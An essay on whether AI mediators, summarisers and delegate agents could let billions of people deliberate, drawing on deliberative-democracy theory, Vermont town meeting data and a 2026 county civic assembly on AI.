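# Whether Billions of People Can Deliberate Through AI Intermediaries

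## What deliberation is and where AI could stand between people

Deliberative democracy is the idea that citizens should settle public questions by discussing them as free and equal people, and that the discussion may change what they want before they vote. In his *Introduction* (2012) to a collection on the subject, the political theorist Jon Elster traces both the idea and the practice to Athens in the fifth century BC. For most of its history, the practice has been limited to about as many people as fit in a room or a public square. Software that can handle ordinary language might change that by relaying, summarizing or even conducting discussions among far more people than could ever hear one another.

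It is less clear that the result would still be a discussion. For example, a government might ask whether to lower the voting age and receive a paragraph from each of a million people. Software could then sort the paragraphs and return one page that lists the main arguments on each side and ends with a sentence most of the writers would probably accept.

Part of this already happens. *Consult*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes an internal tool that extracts topics from responses to government consultations and turns them into dashboards for policy makers. A UK government press release from May 2025, *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, announced the tool's first live use, on a Scottish Government consultation, and said the government hoped to spare officials 75,000 days of manual analysis.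 The process does not require respondents to read one another's responses.

### One road, three ways of deciding

To illustrate the distinctions, suppose thirty households live on a street that drivers use as a short cut. The council offers to close one end to cars and lets the residents decide.

They could simply vote. Seventeen households want the closure and thirteen do not, so the road would close. This is aggregation, which List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, describes as a function that takes people's votes or preferences as they stand and produces a collective decision. Nobody on the street has to know why anybody else voted as they did. In *The Market and the Forum* (1986), Elster objected to basing politics on aggregation alone. He argued that a market can take preferences as given because a shopper's choice mainly affects the shopper, whereas a citizen's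 choice also affects other people, who may fairly object to the preferences behind it. Households that vote for the closure, for example, would send traffic past other people's homes.

Counting also gets harder with a third option, such as closing the road only during school hours. Suppose ten households prefer full closure, then school hours, then the open road. Ten others prefer school hours, then the open road, then full closure. The last ten prefer the open road, then full closure, then school hours. Full closure now beats school hours by twenty to ten, school hours beat the open road by twenty to ten, and the open road beats full closure by twenty to ten, so a majority prefers some other option to each of the three. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. Kenneth Arrow later proved that with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings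 into a collective one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. Any software that condenses many opinions into one text has to weigh them, and it cannot escape trade-offs of this kind.

The residents could also meet and talk. A nurse opposes the closure because an ambulance might lose minutes at the bollards. A neighbour who has asked the ambulance service says its crews carry a key to them, and the nurse drops the objection. The baker then explains that flour arrives by lorry from the end that would close. Several supporters of the closure had not known this, and two of them begin to doubt the plan. This is deliberation, an exchange of reasons in which participants answer one another and may change their views before a decision. List says consensus may or may not emerge, and he finds a mixed model realistic, in which people first talk and then vote.

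List also separates deliberation as a procedure, which gives people the chance to answer one another, from deliberation as behaviour, in which they do answer. The difference matters a lot at large scale, because a website with a million accounts and a reply button could satisfy a loose procedural definition even if hardly anyone replied.

The two sides could also bargain. The baker threatens a formal objection that would delay the closure by a year, the supporters offer a loading bay, and the baker withdraws the threat. Bargaining means reaching agreement by trading concessions, without anyone having to be persuaded, and the baker still thinks the closure is a mistake. Eriksen (2009), in *Explicating Social Action*, sets out Elster's version of the contrast. Someone who argues claims that a statement is valid, whereas someone who bargains relies on threats and promises, which work only if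 the other side believes them. Eriksen adds that real decisions nearly always mix the two and that an observer will struggle to separate them, since people can present an interest as a principle. The baker may talk about ambulance access when the real worry is flour deliveries. Elster saw some value even in this pretence, because nobody in a public debate can defend a plan just by saying "it suits me", and people who keep appealing to the common good may in time come to care about it.

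All three routes can end with the same closed road and the same loading bay, so the council's notice would not show which one the street had taken. The routes differ in how the neighbours dealt with each other. The page about the voting age likewise doesn't show how it was produced. Software merged a million views as they stood, which is aggregation, even though the result is in prose. The page could become part of a deliberation if the people who sent those views then read it, answered its arguments and had a chance to revise what they had sent.

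### Small groups, large publics and Fishkin's trilemma

Democracies have mostly handled the problem of size by letting a few people deliberate for the rest. A mini-public is a randomly selected group of citizens who deliberate on behalf of a larger public. The political scientist James Fishkin (2019), in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking*, finds the model for it in Athens. The Assembly could hold about 6,000 citizens, out of a male citizenry of 30,000 to 60,000. After the Peloponnesian War, a decree of the Assembly became law only if a panel chosen by lot heard the case for and against it and approved it. Modern versions include the citizens' assemblies of British Columbia and Ontario and Fishkin's own Deliberative Poll. In the poll, as List describes it, 130 to 350 randomly chosen people answer a questionnaire, receive balanced briefing papers, spend a weekend in discussion and answer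 the same questions again.

A mini-public does not have to grow with the population it represents. The precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on its size, and the error shrinks in proportion to the square root of that size. A random sample of 500 people can be used to estimate the share in favour of a proposal to within about 4.4 percentage points, at 95% confidence, whether the population is a city of one million or a planet of eight billion. In Fishkin's account, the sample supports a hypothetical inference about what the population, which has not itself deliberated, would conclude if it could consider the issue under good conditions.

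In a mass consultation, a public body invites everyone to send in views. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, cite the comment periods that agencies hold on proposed regulations. Huge numbers of people can take part, but they state their views without engaging with the alternatives, and the agencies struggle to find useful information among many near-identical comments.

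Fishkin calls the underlying difficulty a trilemma. Mass participation, political equality and meaningful deliberation are hard to achieve together, and institutions that secure two of them tend to lose the third. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) give an example for each pair in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* A large-scale vote such as a referendum lets everyone take part and counts every ballot equally, but one voter among ten million has little incentive to study the question. An open online forum can combine wide participation with real argument, but it loses equality because access is uneven and organised interests turn out in large numbers. The Deliberative Poll achieves equality and deliberation by choosing participants by lot and giving each a fair hearing, but it leaves out nearly everybody. Open comment periods arguably achieve only one of the three goals,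 since the people who write in select themselves and do not answer one another.

The trilemma is a claim about existing institutions, and nobody has proved it the way Arrow proved his theorem. Fishkin himself has worked with the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman on designs that would engage an entire population. Much of the difficulty lies in providing facilitators, rooms, and above all hours of people's attention. AI could reduce the need for some of these but would hardly affect the need for others.

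### What language models can do with text

Software for large discussions predates current AI. On Pol.is, the best-known example, participants submit short statements and vote on the statements of others, and the program groups people who vote similarly. Because it uses only the votes, it can show that two residents of the street both reject the closure, but not that one is worried about ambulances and the other about flour. A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, and a user can direct it in plain language to do almost any task that involves text. Given the two residents' own paragraphs, it can identify their reasons, recognize that a third paragraph answers one of them, translate all three into another language or simpler wording, and write a new sentence that all the residents might sign. Tessler and colleagues note that the model follows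 no fixed rule that an outsider could check, which conflicts with the demand that citizens be able to see how a democratic procedure works. Anyone with the voting data can recompute a Pol.is grouping, but there is no comparable way to recompute a paragraph written by a model.

### Five roles for AI

*New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) lists five roles for AI in deliberation: moderation, translation, summarisation, help with writing, and facilitation. *Agora* (2026) cites McKinney's list of eleven applications in citizens' assemblies alone, from setting the agenda to generating consensus statements. Both lists sort by task, but for the question of scale it is more useful to sort by whether the people themselves take part. An AI intermediary is any AI system that stands between people in a discussion, and there are two main kinds. An AI mediator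 moderates, summarises or drafts for people who are present. An AI delegate speaks, ranks options or bargains for a person who is absent.

Moderation is the mediator's most familiar job. The system monitors speaking time, checks for abuse, draws in people who have said little and suggests which comments to read next. This saves the labour of trained facilitators, which is a serious constraint because ten million people talking in groups of ten would need a million facilitators. Enríquez and colleagues stress that the cost of each additional participant then depends on the price of computing, which has been falling roughly tenfold a year for a given quality. But participants still do all the listening and talking themselves, and in groups of ten each hears only nine others.

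A summariser sorts and condenses thousands of contributions that staff would otherwise have to work through, and it can spare participants from reading more than they could ever get through. People still have to write the contributions, and someone has to check the summary against them. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* points out that every compression determines what remains visible and what disappears. Consult's dashboards go to policy makers, but a summary can help participants answer one another only if it comes back to them.

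A common statement is a text meant to express a position that a group's members can jointly endorse. Unlike a summary, which should be faithful to what people said, it succeeds if they accept it, and it may contain a compromise that nobody had proposed. The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind, drafts such statements from the members' written opinions and redrafts them after their criticisms. This spares the group the long work of finding a wording, but members must still set out their opinions, study the drafts and object to them. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) argues that human attention limits all mediation, because the machine can take in any number of opinions but participants have to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on.

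They propose using delegates. On Habermolt, the platform they built, an agent interviews its user and then takes part in deliberations while the user is away. Unlike mediation, this spares the user from having to be present. The user still has to instruct the agent and, if they bother, check and correct what it did afterwards. Enríquez and colleagues would not use delegates. They want AI to support citizens rather than stand in for them, because they think changed preferences, empathy and mutual justification all require human engagement. The street example illustrates their concern. If the nurse's agent is told about the key to the bollards and drops the objection, the nurse at home still believes that the ambulance will be late.

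Simulation goes furthest because it has no participants. A model uses general data about a population, or records of particular individuals, to generate what people of various kinds might say to one another. The organisers don't have to recruit, schedule or pay anyone, but they still have to find out whether real people would have said similar things. Low and colleagues accept that simulation can help to test a hypothesis or find the weak points of a proposal, but they also observe that the people it imitates cannot see or correct what it attributes to them. A council could run a thousand simulated meetings about the road in an afternoon without any of the thirty households hearing a neighbour's reasons.

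## What could count as a debate among billions of people

It is less clear what deliberation would look like among eight billion people than among thirty households meeting in a kitchen. In *Five dimensions of scaling democratic deliberation*, McKinney and Chwalisz (2025) complain that people speak of deliberation "at scale" without saying whether they mean involving most of a population, involving all of it, or holding discussions at a higher level of government. They distinguish five ways to scale deliberation: out (more participants in one process), up (transnational and global questions), across (more processes on more subjects), deep (more influence on decisions) and in (better discussion). A debate among billions would have to scale out and up together, and it would need some depth to affect decisions.

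### Four conditions

Whether governments should cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere is a question that affects everyone. A rice farmer who depends on the monsoon may fear that spraying would weaken the rains, while a bus driver in a city with deadly heatwaves may want it to start next year. By the definition of deliberation, the two are part of one debate only if four conditions hold. They must be addressing the same question. The farmer's reason must reach people who disagree, such as the driver. Somebody must answer it, and the answer must get back to people who share the farmer's worry. All of this must happen while views, or the decision itself, can still change.

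Each of them can be read strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, others must hear and answer the farmer personally, while on the loose reading they only have to hear and answer the worry about the monsoon, whoever raises it. There are eight billion people, but surely far fewer distinct reasons for and against spraying.

Political theorists have proposed at least six forms a debate on this scale could take. Everyone might hear everyone else, or everyone might follow the same arguments through shared media. Many separate conversations might join into one system. A random sample of people might deliberate for the rest, or a chamber might represent every outlook but not every person. Each person might also imagine other people's views and weigh them. Much of the disagreement among theorists is about whether a loose definition of "debate" is good enough.

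### Everyone hears everyone

The strict reading originates with the philosopher Joshua Cohen, who in 1989 described a democratic association whose members justify its terms to one another through public argument among equals. In *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, the political theorist Landemore points out that this early version doesn't mention representatives or limit the argument to some citizens.

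She works out what it would take in France by dividing 67 million people into 670,000 assemblies of 100. Within each assembly, people talk in small groups and rotate until everyone has talked with everyone else. They then move to new assemblies and repeat the process until every person in France has talked with every other. This design guarantees the first three conditions. But a person can meet at most 99 new people in a round, so the process needs at least 676,000 rounds, or more than 1,800 years at one round a day.

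Landemore concludes that theorists should give up the ideal of including everyone in one discussion, both because it would take too much time and because most of the conversations would nearly repeat earlier ones, as people kept meeting others who think much as the last person did. A referendum should in theory involve everybody, yet people generally accept the result if half the electorate turns out. By analogy, she suggests, mass deliberation might be legitimate if 10 to 15 percent of the population took part in randomly selected assemblies. For the whole world, that would still mean 800 million to 1.2 billion people.

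Landemore acknowledges a weakness in the analogy, since people who stay at home on polling day could have voted, whereas most people who would like to join an assembly chosen by lot cannot. She answers that everyone would at least be in the pool by default. She also calls the percentage somewhat arbitrary and thinks a better cut-off might be the point at which the assemblies have covered a sufficient range of views. But if the test is the range of views rather than the number of people, a single assembly of 150 people with an open website beside it might be enough. Landemore replies that this would leave millions watching a few hundred, so the number of participants still matters. Her two standards could give very different cut-offs. On a narrow question, the arguments might run out after a few thousand people had spoken, and it is unclear what the next hundred million would add beyond their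 own participation.

*AI-enabled deliberative democracy*, a post on the blog Equality by Lot, puts the limit for meaningful deliberation at a few hundred people and treats both deliberation and mass participation as, at best, tools for getting good outcomes. Anyone who agrees can give up the ideal of mass deliberation without loss, but giving it up is a serious loss for those who think laws get their authority from discussion among the people who must obey them.

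Cyril Velikanov and Alexander Prossove want to hold a single online debate that includes everyone. On their platform, each participant addresses the whole community and gets back an integrated view of what it has said, with algorithms clustering the proposals. Landemore likes the idea but notes that nobody would read everything, let alone answer it. She suspects that many would scroll passively because one voice among hundreds of thousands counts for so little. If they did, the platform would not differ much from a newspaper with a very large readership.

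### The same arguments for everyone

Shared media can easily meet the first two conditions. If most of the world followed one televised debate about spraying, people would have a common question, and the bus driver could hear the farmer's reason from whoever presented it. Machine translation could remove one of the obstacles that keep such audiences national. Viewers may change their minds and, where there is a vote, can vote accordingly.

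Viewers of a broadcast debate cannot reply to it. Only the studio guests can, and an editor picks them. A language model that rewrote the debate to suit each viewer's interests and reading level would probably hold more people's attention, but viewers could no longer assume, as they can with shared media, that others had heard the same arguments.

### Many conversations in one system

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought that treating society as one enormous seminar was both impractical and undesirable. He wanted deliberation to structure only parliaments, courts and public agencies. Landemore takes his reason to be that people should be free to associate and to set their own agendas without political pressure. In his account, newspapers, associations and everyday argument form a "wild" complex outside the formal institutions, and it belongs to no single assembly. The media, parties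 and civic groups pass the opinions formed there to the institutions that decide. Habermas compares these go-betweens to sluices, which let some water through and hold some back.

Later theorists built this into a general account. Parkinson and Mansbridge's *Deliberative Systems* collects work that applies it to everything from villages to global networks. An essay by Jane Mansbridge and seven co-authors became its manifesto, and Owen and Smith quote it at length in *Deliberation, Democracy and the Systemic Turn*. The essay starts from the claim that no single forum, however well designed, could legitimate most of the decisions a democracy takes. It defines a system as a set of distinct but partly interdependent parts that divide the work among them, so that a change in one part changes some others. In a deliberative system, people handle conflict by talking, which includes arguing, demonstrating,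 expressing and persuading. The parts include the state's binding decisions, the activities that prepare them, informal talk about them, and talk about common concerns that no state is going to settle. On this account, an observer should judge the whole system as well as each part.

On this account, billions of people could share a debate even if no two of them ever attended the same meeting. A change in one part of the system should cause changes in others, and this requirement gives a usable test. Suppose villagers in Bihar and a residents' group in Phoenix both discuss spraying. If no argument from either place ever affects what people say or decide in the other, the two conversations are not part of the same system.

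The theory's critics think it is too easily satisfied. Owen and Smith warn that it could lead people to call a system deliberative when citizens hardly deliberate with one another. One model they criticize is the political philosopher Robert Goodin's "distributed deliberation", in which the party caucus, the parliamentary debate, the election campaign and the bargaining after the election each supply some of the virtues of deliberation in turn, but no stage has them all. Under this model, citizens never need to reason together. Owen and Smith object that people who reason together can arrive at shared reasons that none of them started with, and that nobody has shown that a sequence of institutions can do the same.

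Their other main example is Pauline Hanson, an Australian populist politician. The political theorist John Dryzek argued that Hanson's rhetoric, including its racial stereotypes, made Australia more deliberative in one sense, because it led people to articulate discourses they had ignored or taken for granted, which could then be set against each other in public. Owen and Smith think this argument comes close to excusing speech that lacks even minimal respect for the people it concerns. *If Deliberation is Everything, Maybe it's Nothing* argues more generally that theorists have stretched the word "deliberation", which once meant a respectful exchange of reasons among equals, until it often covers a fractious struggle to strike a deal.

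Landemore doubts that unregulated talk can set a fair agenda, since some people are never heard in it. Habermas conceded that the wild public sphere is more exposed to unequal power than a parliament, but thought its freedom worth the risk. We also have less reason to expect people across the whole planet to be discussing the same question. The villagers may be talking about rain while the residents in Phoenix talk about electricity bills.

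### A random sample, and why anyone should defer to it

In a mini-public, all four conditions can hold for the few hundred participants. Everyone else has only Fishkin's inference about what they would have concluded. The philosopher Lafont (2017) argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* that this inference does not give them a reason to accept the mini-public's decision as their own.

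Lafont starts from mutual justification. Citizens force laws on one another, so they owe one another reasons that everyone could reasonably accept. A decision must therefore be good, and the people who must obey it must also be able to endorse it. Mini-publics seem attractive because they appear to serve both aims. Discussion acts as a filter that turns raw opinion into considered judgement, and random selection makes the panel a mirror of the people. Lafont argues that the case for letting such panels decide can rest on the filter or on the mirror, but that neither argument supports the other.

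If people should trust the panel because it filters raw opinion into considered judgement, it is hard to see why its members should be ordinary citizens. Experts might filter better, and so might a panel that included foreigners or left out anyone likely to be biased, as courts do when they select juries. It is also unclear why the public should go on voting in elections if considered judgement outranks raw opinion. Trusting the panel because its members mirror the public is also hard to justify, since their views often change a great deal during the discussion, leaving them less like everyone else on the point at issue.

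In a Deliberative Poll held in Japan in 2011, support for a switch to individually funded pensions fell from 69 percent of participants before the discussion to 29 percent afterwards. Someone at home who liked the idea could not know whether a weekend of discussion would have changed their mind too. Lafont considers it blind deference for that person to follow the panel anyway.

Fishkin replies that deference to the sample need not be blind. The Japanese participants turned against the plan largely because they realised that they would carry the investment risk themselves, a reason anybody can consider. He adds that a government has to act on some reading of public opinion, and that if a jury voted before and after a trial, nobody would convict on the first vote. He also regards the sample as second best. He and Ackerman have proposed a national holiday on which nearly everyone would deliberate,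 so few people would have to defer to a discussion they had missed.

The jury comparison gives a minister a good reason to read one poll rather than the other, but it gives citizens at home less reason to let either poll settle the matter. The appeal to reasons is more promising, but it depends on those reasons reaching people outside the sample and on those people being able to answer them. The second and third conditions therefore apply to the whole population again, although the sample was supposed to make them unnecessary. Fishkin also prefers mass deliberation, and so concedes much of what Lafont wants.

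In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont accepts mini-publics in principle, but prefers using them to support wider participation rather than to make decisions. Her example of how ordinary citizens can force a hearing is a legal challenge in a constitutional court. Fishkin thinks such challenges involve far too few people, and Landemore objects that a few appointed people would do the deliberating.

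A global sample would make the problem worse. With 500 seats for eight billion people, a country of five million would probably have nobody on the panel. Its citizens would have to accept fair sampling as reason enough to trust strangers who live under other laws and mostly speak other languages.

### Every discourse, though not every person

Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer suggest representing discourses, which are shared ways of understanding an issue, each with its own assumptions and typical arguments. People might see spraying as emergency medicine for the planet, as reckless interference with nature, or as one more thing that rich countries impose on poor ones. A "chamber of discourses" would have somebody to speak for each discourse. Its size would depend on the number of discourses, so it could stay small as the population grew.

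John Stuart Mill hoped for something similar from parliament, which he called a "Congress of Opinions". He wanted everyone to be able to find a member who would argue their view in front of opponents at least as well as they could themselves. Those who lost should be able to see that their view had been heard and had lost to what the majority thought were better reasons.

This is the loose reading in its purest form, and it handles the exchange of reasons well. Owen and Smith raise two difficulties for designs of this type. First, institutions help to shape perspectives, so a reform that produces more of them may only have split society further. Second, the people in the chamber depend on citizens outside who can develop arguments and judge their representatives, and the chamber does nothing to create such citizens. Also, if each discourse has one seat, the chamber does not show whether a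 thousand people hold a view or three billion do, so a decision would still need some kind of vote.

Mill's hope also requires an audience. The farmer has to hear the speech about the monsoon to say whether it expresses their own view.

### Weighing absent people in imagination

Goodin also proposed "deliberation within". Billions of people cannot all join one conversation, but each can try to imagine the others taking part and argue the matter out privately before voting. Everyone can do this at the same time, so the number of people is no obstacle. This resembles real conversation, where listeners do much of the weighing silently.

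According to *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, however, deliberation has to take place in public and "not merely in the privacy of one's mind". Rousseau's citizens, by contrast, reflect alone on what is right for society and then vote in the assembly. People who reflect alone can miss objections that others would raise. In the dispute over the closed road, supporters of the closure learned about the flour deliveries only because the baker was there to mention them.

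A chatbot could play the rice farmer, and it would probably know more about monsoon agriculture than the bus driver does. The driver might understand the stakes much better afterward, but the actual farmer would not have taken part in the exchange or had a chance to correct it.

### Publics as organised groups

All the accounts except the systems account start from individuals or their views, while a rival tradition starts from groups. For the American philosopher John Dewey, a public forms when people affected by a problem recognise it and act together to deal with it. On this view, citizens form their opinions in unions, congregations, parties and movements, so they don't arrive with finished opinions that someone can sample or summarise. These bodies also make defeat tolerable, because a group that loses this year can hope to win later if it keeps taking part.

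ISAIAH, a multi-faith organising group in Minnesota, brings together churches, 46 Islamic centres and community organisations, white working-class people in rural areas, and 500 child-care centres. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, ISAIAH's progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim coalition and part of its rural base supported the ruling. Its leaders had met regularly for years to work through conflicting interests, and after some difficult discussions the group stayed together. The following year it helped to win a large package of social legislation. The members had not persuaded one another about abortion, and much of what they did was closer to bargaining than to deliberation.

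Participants in a random sample have no such history and go home when the weekend is over. Even if they exchanged reasons perfectly, they could not commit a wider group to a compromise and would not be there to keep it. The criticism applies less to systems theory, which counts advocacy groups and associations among its parts. But focusing on organised groups makes it easy to overlook people who don't belong to one. Rice farmers who have no association might do better in a random sample, which would probably include a few of them, than in a debate among organised publics.

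If publics are groups, it matters whether AI strengthens or weakens them. A campaign that uses software to send every voter a different appeal may win an election but leave its supporters with little in common. An AI mediator might help a movement's factions find a position they can share.

### Which conditions an AI intermediary could restore

At the scale of billions, the six proposals compare as follows.

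| Proposal | Shared question | Reasons reach opponents | Replies | Views or decisions can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone hears everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Views can, but no decision comes within a lifetime |
| Shared media | Yes, if people follow the same outlets | Yes, if editors include them | Only from people on air | Views can, and decisions through votes |
| Deliberative system | Not guaranteed | Only where something links the groups | Only where the link runs both ways | Yes, if the deciding institutions respond |
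| Random sample | Inside the panel | Inside the panel | Inside the panel | The panel's views can, and decisions if a government listens |
| Chamber of discourses | Inside the chamber | Inside the chamber | Inside the chamber | The same as for a random sample |
| Imagination | Each person frames it alone | Only as others imagine them | None | Views can, and decisions through votes |

The most common failure is in the replies. One person's argument can reach billions because it is easy to copy, but that person cannot read billions of answers. Language models could help a lot. An AI mediator could read every response to the farmer's argument, group the responses, show the strongest ones to people who share the worry about the monsoon, and carry their answers back. Landemore suggests related uses, such as noticing when a discussion has stopped producing new ideas and moving a promising argument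 from one assembly to another. The second use would provide a link between assemblies that otherwise depends on journalists, parties and chance.

Whether this restores the condition depends on how strictly one reads it. McKinney and Chwalisz lean towards the strict reading, in which participants talk and listen to one another, largely in real time. By that standard, Pol.is on its own is closer to opinion mapping, and calling the Habermas Machine's process "deliberation" stretches the word because its users do not interact directly. They would like to see whether such tools can be combined with in-person meetings. On the loose reading, an exchange through software could count, as long as the answers come back to people who can still revise their views. Landemore draws a similar line, arguing that an AI that merges everyone's written opinions can start a deliberation but cannot replace one.

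AI can do less about the shared question. Software can detect that two groups are discussing the same thing in different words, but somebody has to decide what the question is, and that decision gives them power over the debate. *AI-enabled deliberative democracy* lists the choices that a black-box system might make: who speaks, which claims are true, which ideas deserve attention and when a discussion should stop. Landemore worries that such a system could spread a hateful idea simply because it was catching on, and proposes an ethics committee as one safeguard. The blog post is sarcastic about that remedy. The worry is reasonable, because only the mediator would have processed all billion replies, and no committee could repeat that work.

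Decisions are the hardest part to restore. No government answers to all eight billion people, and better software would not create one. Even within a single country, connecting deliberation to power is slow work that depends on relationships with officials and politicians, according to McKinney and Chwalisz. People can change their views without such a government or those relationships, but they would still need time to read the replies the software brought them.

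## How individual attention limits the size of a discussion

Most citizens of a nation state cannot discuss politics directly with one another, and only a small percentage can talk with their representatives. In *Polyarchy, Pluralism, and Scale*, a lecture given in Bergen, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1984) granted that electronics could in principle remove the obstacle of distance, but called the limits set by time "inexorable". He invited his audience to check this by multiplying the number of messages a highly participatory process would produce by the minutes a meaningful message takes.

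The total reading time becomes large even for groups much smaller than a nation. If a representative has 100,000 constituents and one in ten writes a letter about a bill, reading them all at three minutes each takes 500 hours, or twelve and a half 40-hour weeks.

If the world's eight billion people each spoke for one minute, one after another without a break, they would take about 15,200 years. Reading is faster, but at 250 words a minute, one person would still need about 3,000 years of nonstop reading to read fifty words from everybody. Someone who read for an hour a day for sixty years could read the contributions of about 6.6 million people, fewer than one in a thousand.

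*The Chairman's Problem* (1961), an earlier essay, starts from the equal right to speak. A chairman who wants to honour that right divides the length of the meeting by the number of people present. In a three-hour meeting, twelve people get fifteen minutes each, which may be enough, but the 6,000 citizens who fitted into the Athenian Assembly would have had 1.8 seconds each. A longer meeting gives everyone more time to speak, but it also takes more time from every listener. If each person speaks to everyone for a minute, the total attention needed grows with the square of the number of people. Thirty people need fifteen hours of attention in total, and three hundred need 1,500.

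### Passing the discussion upwards

Small groups avoid this because they can all meet at the same time. In a group of ten that talks for an hour and a half, each member can speak for nine minutes, and 800 million such groups could include the whole human population in one afternoon.

To share arguments between groups, each group could send one member to a second meeting with delegates from nine other groups, and so on. Eight billion people would need ten layers of meetings, the last of which would be a single group of eight. Nine in ten people would attend only the first meeting, while the eight who reached the last would spend fifteen hours in discussion.

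Some of the content is lost each time a delegate reports what a group said. Suppose, for illustration, that each handover keeps 90 percent of it. After nine handovers, about 39 percent would remain. If the top group's answer then went back down through the same layers, about 15 percent would remain after the round trip.

Delegates may not be able to preserve even 90 percent of the content at each handover. A delegate at the second layer has nine minutes to convey what ten people said in ninety, or 54 seconds per person. At the third layer, a delegate has about five seconds per person. Delegates could preserve 90 percent only if people mostly repeated one another, and they would most easily drop an argument that only one person had made. Groups of a hundred would need only five layers, and at 90 percent per handover, 66 percent of the content would survive all four handovers. But each person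 would then have only 54 seconds to speak at the first meeting.

### Who speaks at a Vermont town meeting

Town meetings in Vermont provide good evidence of how this works. In many towns there, voters gather once a year to debate and pass the town's budget and other business. Frank Bryan, a political scientist at the University of Vermont, spent decades sending students to these meetings to record who spoke and how often. *Participation by Meeting Size*, a chart from this research, covers 1,433 meetings between 1970 and 1998. The more people attended, the smaller the share who spoke at all. A straight line based on attendance explains 47 percent of the variation in that share. A curve on which each doubling of attendance lowers the share by the same number of percentage points fits better, explaining 57 percent, so the share falls fastest among the smallest meetings.

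*Democracy as Public Talk*, a draft chapter by Bryan, reports that 46 of the 81 people at a 1986 meeting in Montgomery spoke, compared with 68 of the 315 at a 1994 meeting in North Hero. North Hero had more speakers in total, as larger meetings tend to, but nearly four in five people there said nothing. The meeting lasted just over six hours, so an equal division of the time would have given each person 69 seconds.

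Bryan also tested other explanations. Crowded halls made no difference, and neither did the weather once he allowed for the length of the meeting. At night meetings, 39 percent of attenders spoke, compared with 46 percent at day meetings. But night meetings were also much shorter, averaging two and a half hours rather than nearly four, and the gap almost vanished when Bryan compared meetings of similar length. Size and length together explain about 70 percent of the variation in the share who speak. Some of the link with length may arise because meetings last longer when many people want to talk.

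A discussion may be good even if few people speak. Somebody who sat silently in North Hero may have heard a neighbour make the point they would have made, and Bryan (2007) remarks in *Town Meeting* that deliberation needs listeners as well as talkers. Still, the data show that people are already far from speaking equally in meetings of a few hundred. In an interview about his book *Real Democracy*, Bryan also says that real democracy cannot exist at the mass level and that electronic devices will not change this. His records are not enough to settle that, because they cover only in-person meetings.

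### Forty hours on one question

A thorough discussion requires more than speaking time. In the spring of 2026, Snohomish County in Washington State held a civic assembly, a type of mini-public, on how the county government should use AI. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* reports that organisers mailed 15,000 letters to find participants. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that members met over three weekends and received $500 each. They listened to experts, studied the county's existing AI tools, acted out scenes such as a 911 call with an obtuse machine, and commented on one another's proposals with sticky notes. Thirty-five recommendations got the 80 percent support they needed.

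New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 residents did more than 1,000 hours of work in total. The National Civic League also gave the number of residents as 40 at the start, but KNKX and Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* both put it at 29. Mehr Demokratie's article says the group worked for around 40 hours. If that means 40 hours per member, the total is about 1,160 hours.

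Some members still wanted more time. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, complained that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres. The facilitators had to keep to the schedule and focus on what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote their environmental proposals on their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to add them as an appendix.

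If everyone in the world did the same amount of work, it would take about 276 million assemblies of 29 people, but each person would still spend only forty hours, as long as the assemblies didn't have to hear one another. The time each person spends does increase with the number of questions, so anyone who gave this much attention to ten public questions a year would spend ten working weeks on them.

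### Why one voter among millions may not bother

Forty hours is a lot to ask of people whose votes will almost certainly not change the result. The economist Anthony Downs worked out the consequences in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). In a passage that Cafe Hayek (2017) quotes, Downs calls the individual vote "lost in a sea of other votes". A voter enjoys the benefits of a well-informed electorate without having learned anything, and cannot produce those benefits alone if everyone else is badly informed. Since learning takes effort either way, a self-interested voter will skip it, a choice known as rational ignorance.

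Studying an issue is worthwhile for a voter only if *p* × *B* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that their vote decides the result, *B* is what the better result is worth to them, and *c* is the cost of finding out which result is better. If the better result is worth $10,000 to a voter whose chance of deciding the vote is one in ten million, the expected gain from studying is a tenth of a cent. Even if AI cut the time needed to learn which result is better from forty hours to one, or to a minute, studying would still not be worthwhile.

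The same reasoning applies to taking part in a discussion. Following an opponent's argument takes work, and the outcome will be the same if one reader in ten million skips it.

Small assemblies change the calculation because *p* is much larger. In Snohomish, a proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments failed with 79 percent support. If all 29 members voted, one more vote would have carried it. Bryan found something similar in Vermont, where citizens go to considerable trouble to take part if the meeting is small enough for them to make a difference and the issue matters to them. In 2006, he would have expected about 18 percent of Sheffield's 400 registered voters to attend, based on the size of the town, but 42 percent came. Bryan attributes the higher turnout to the issue of wind towers.

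Downs's calculation leaves out people who follow politics because they enjoy it or feel they should, but it is still a serious problem for any plan that relies on millions of people each doing careful, unpaid work.

### Is the shortage of time a political choice?

Nick Vlahos, who works on democratic innovation at the National Civic League, argues in *Why Millions Can Deliberate* (2026) that when people say a million citizens cannot deliberate, they often mean that a million citizens cannot all stop working, travel, prepare, talk and go back to work without disrupting the economy. Modern societies expect citizens to take part in democracy outside working hours, whereas Athens paid them to do so. Its small agenda-setting council worked alongside a mass assembly and large juries. In Vlahos's view, mini-publics have become popular partly because they fit into a working week that leaves most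 people no time for politics. He would treat participation as civic labour, with protected hours and public pay, as jury service already is to some extent.

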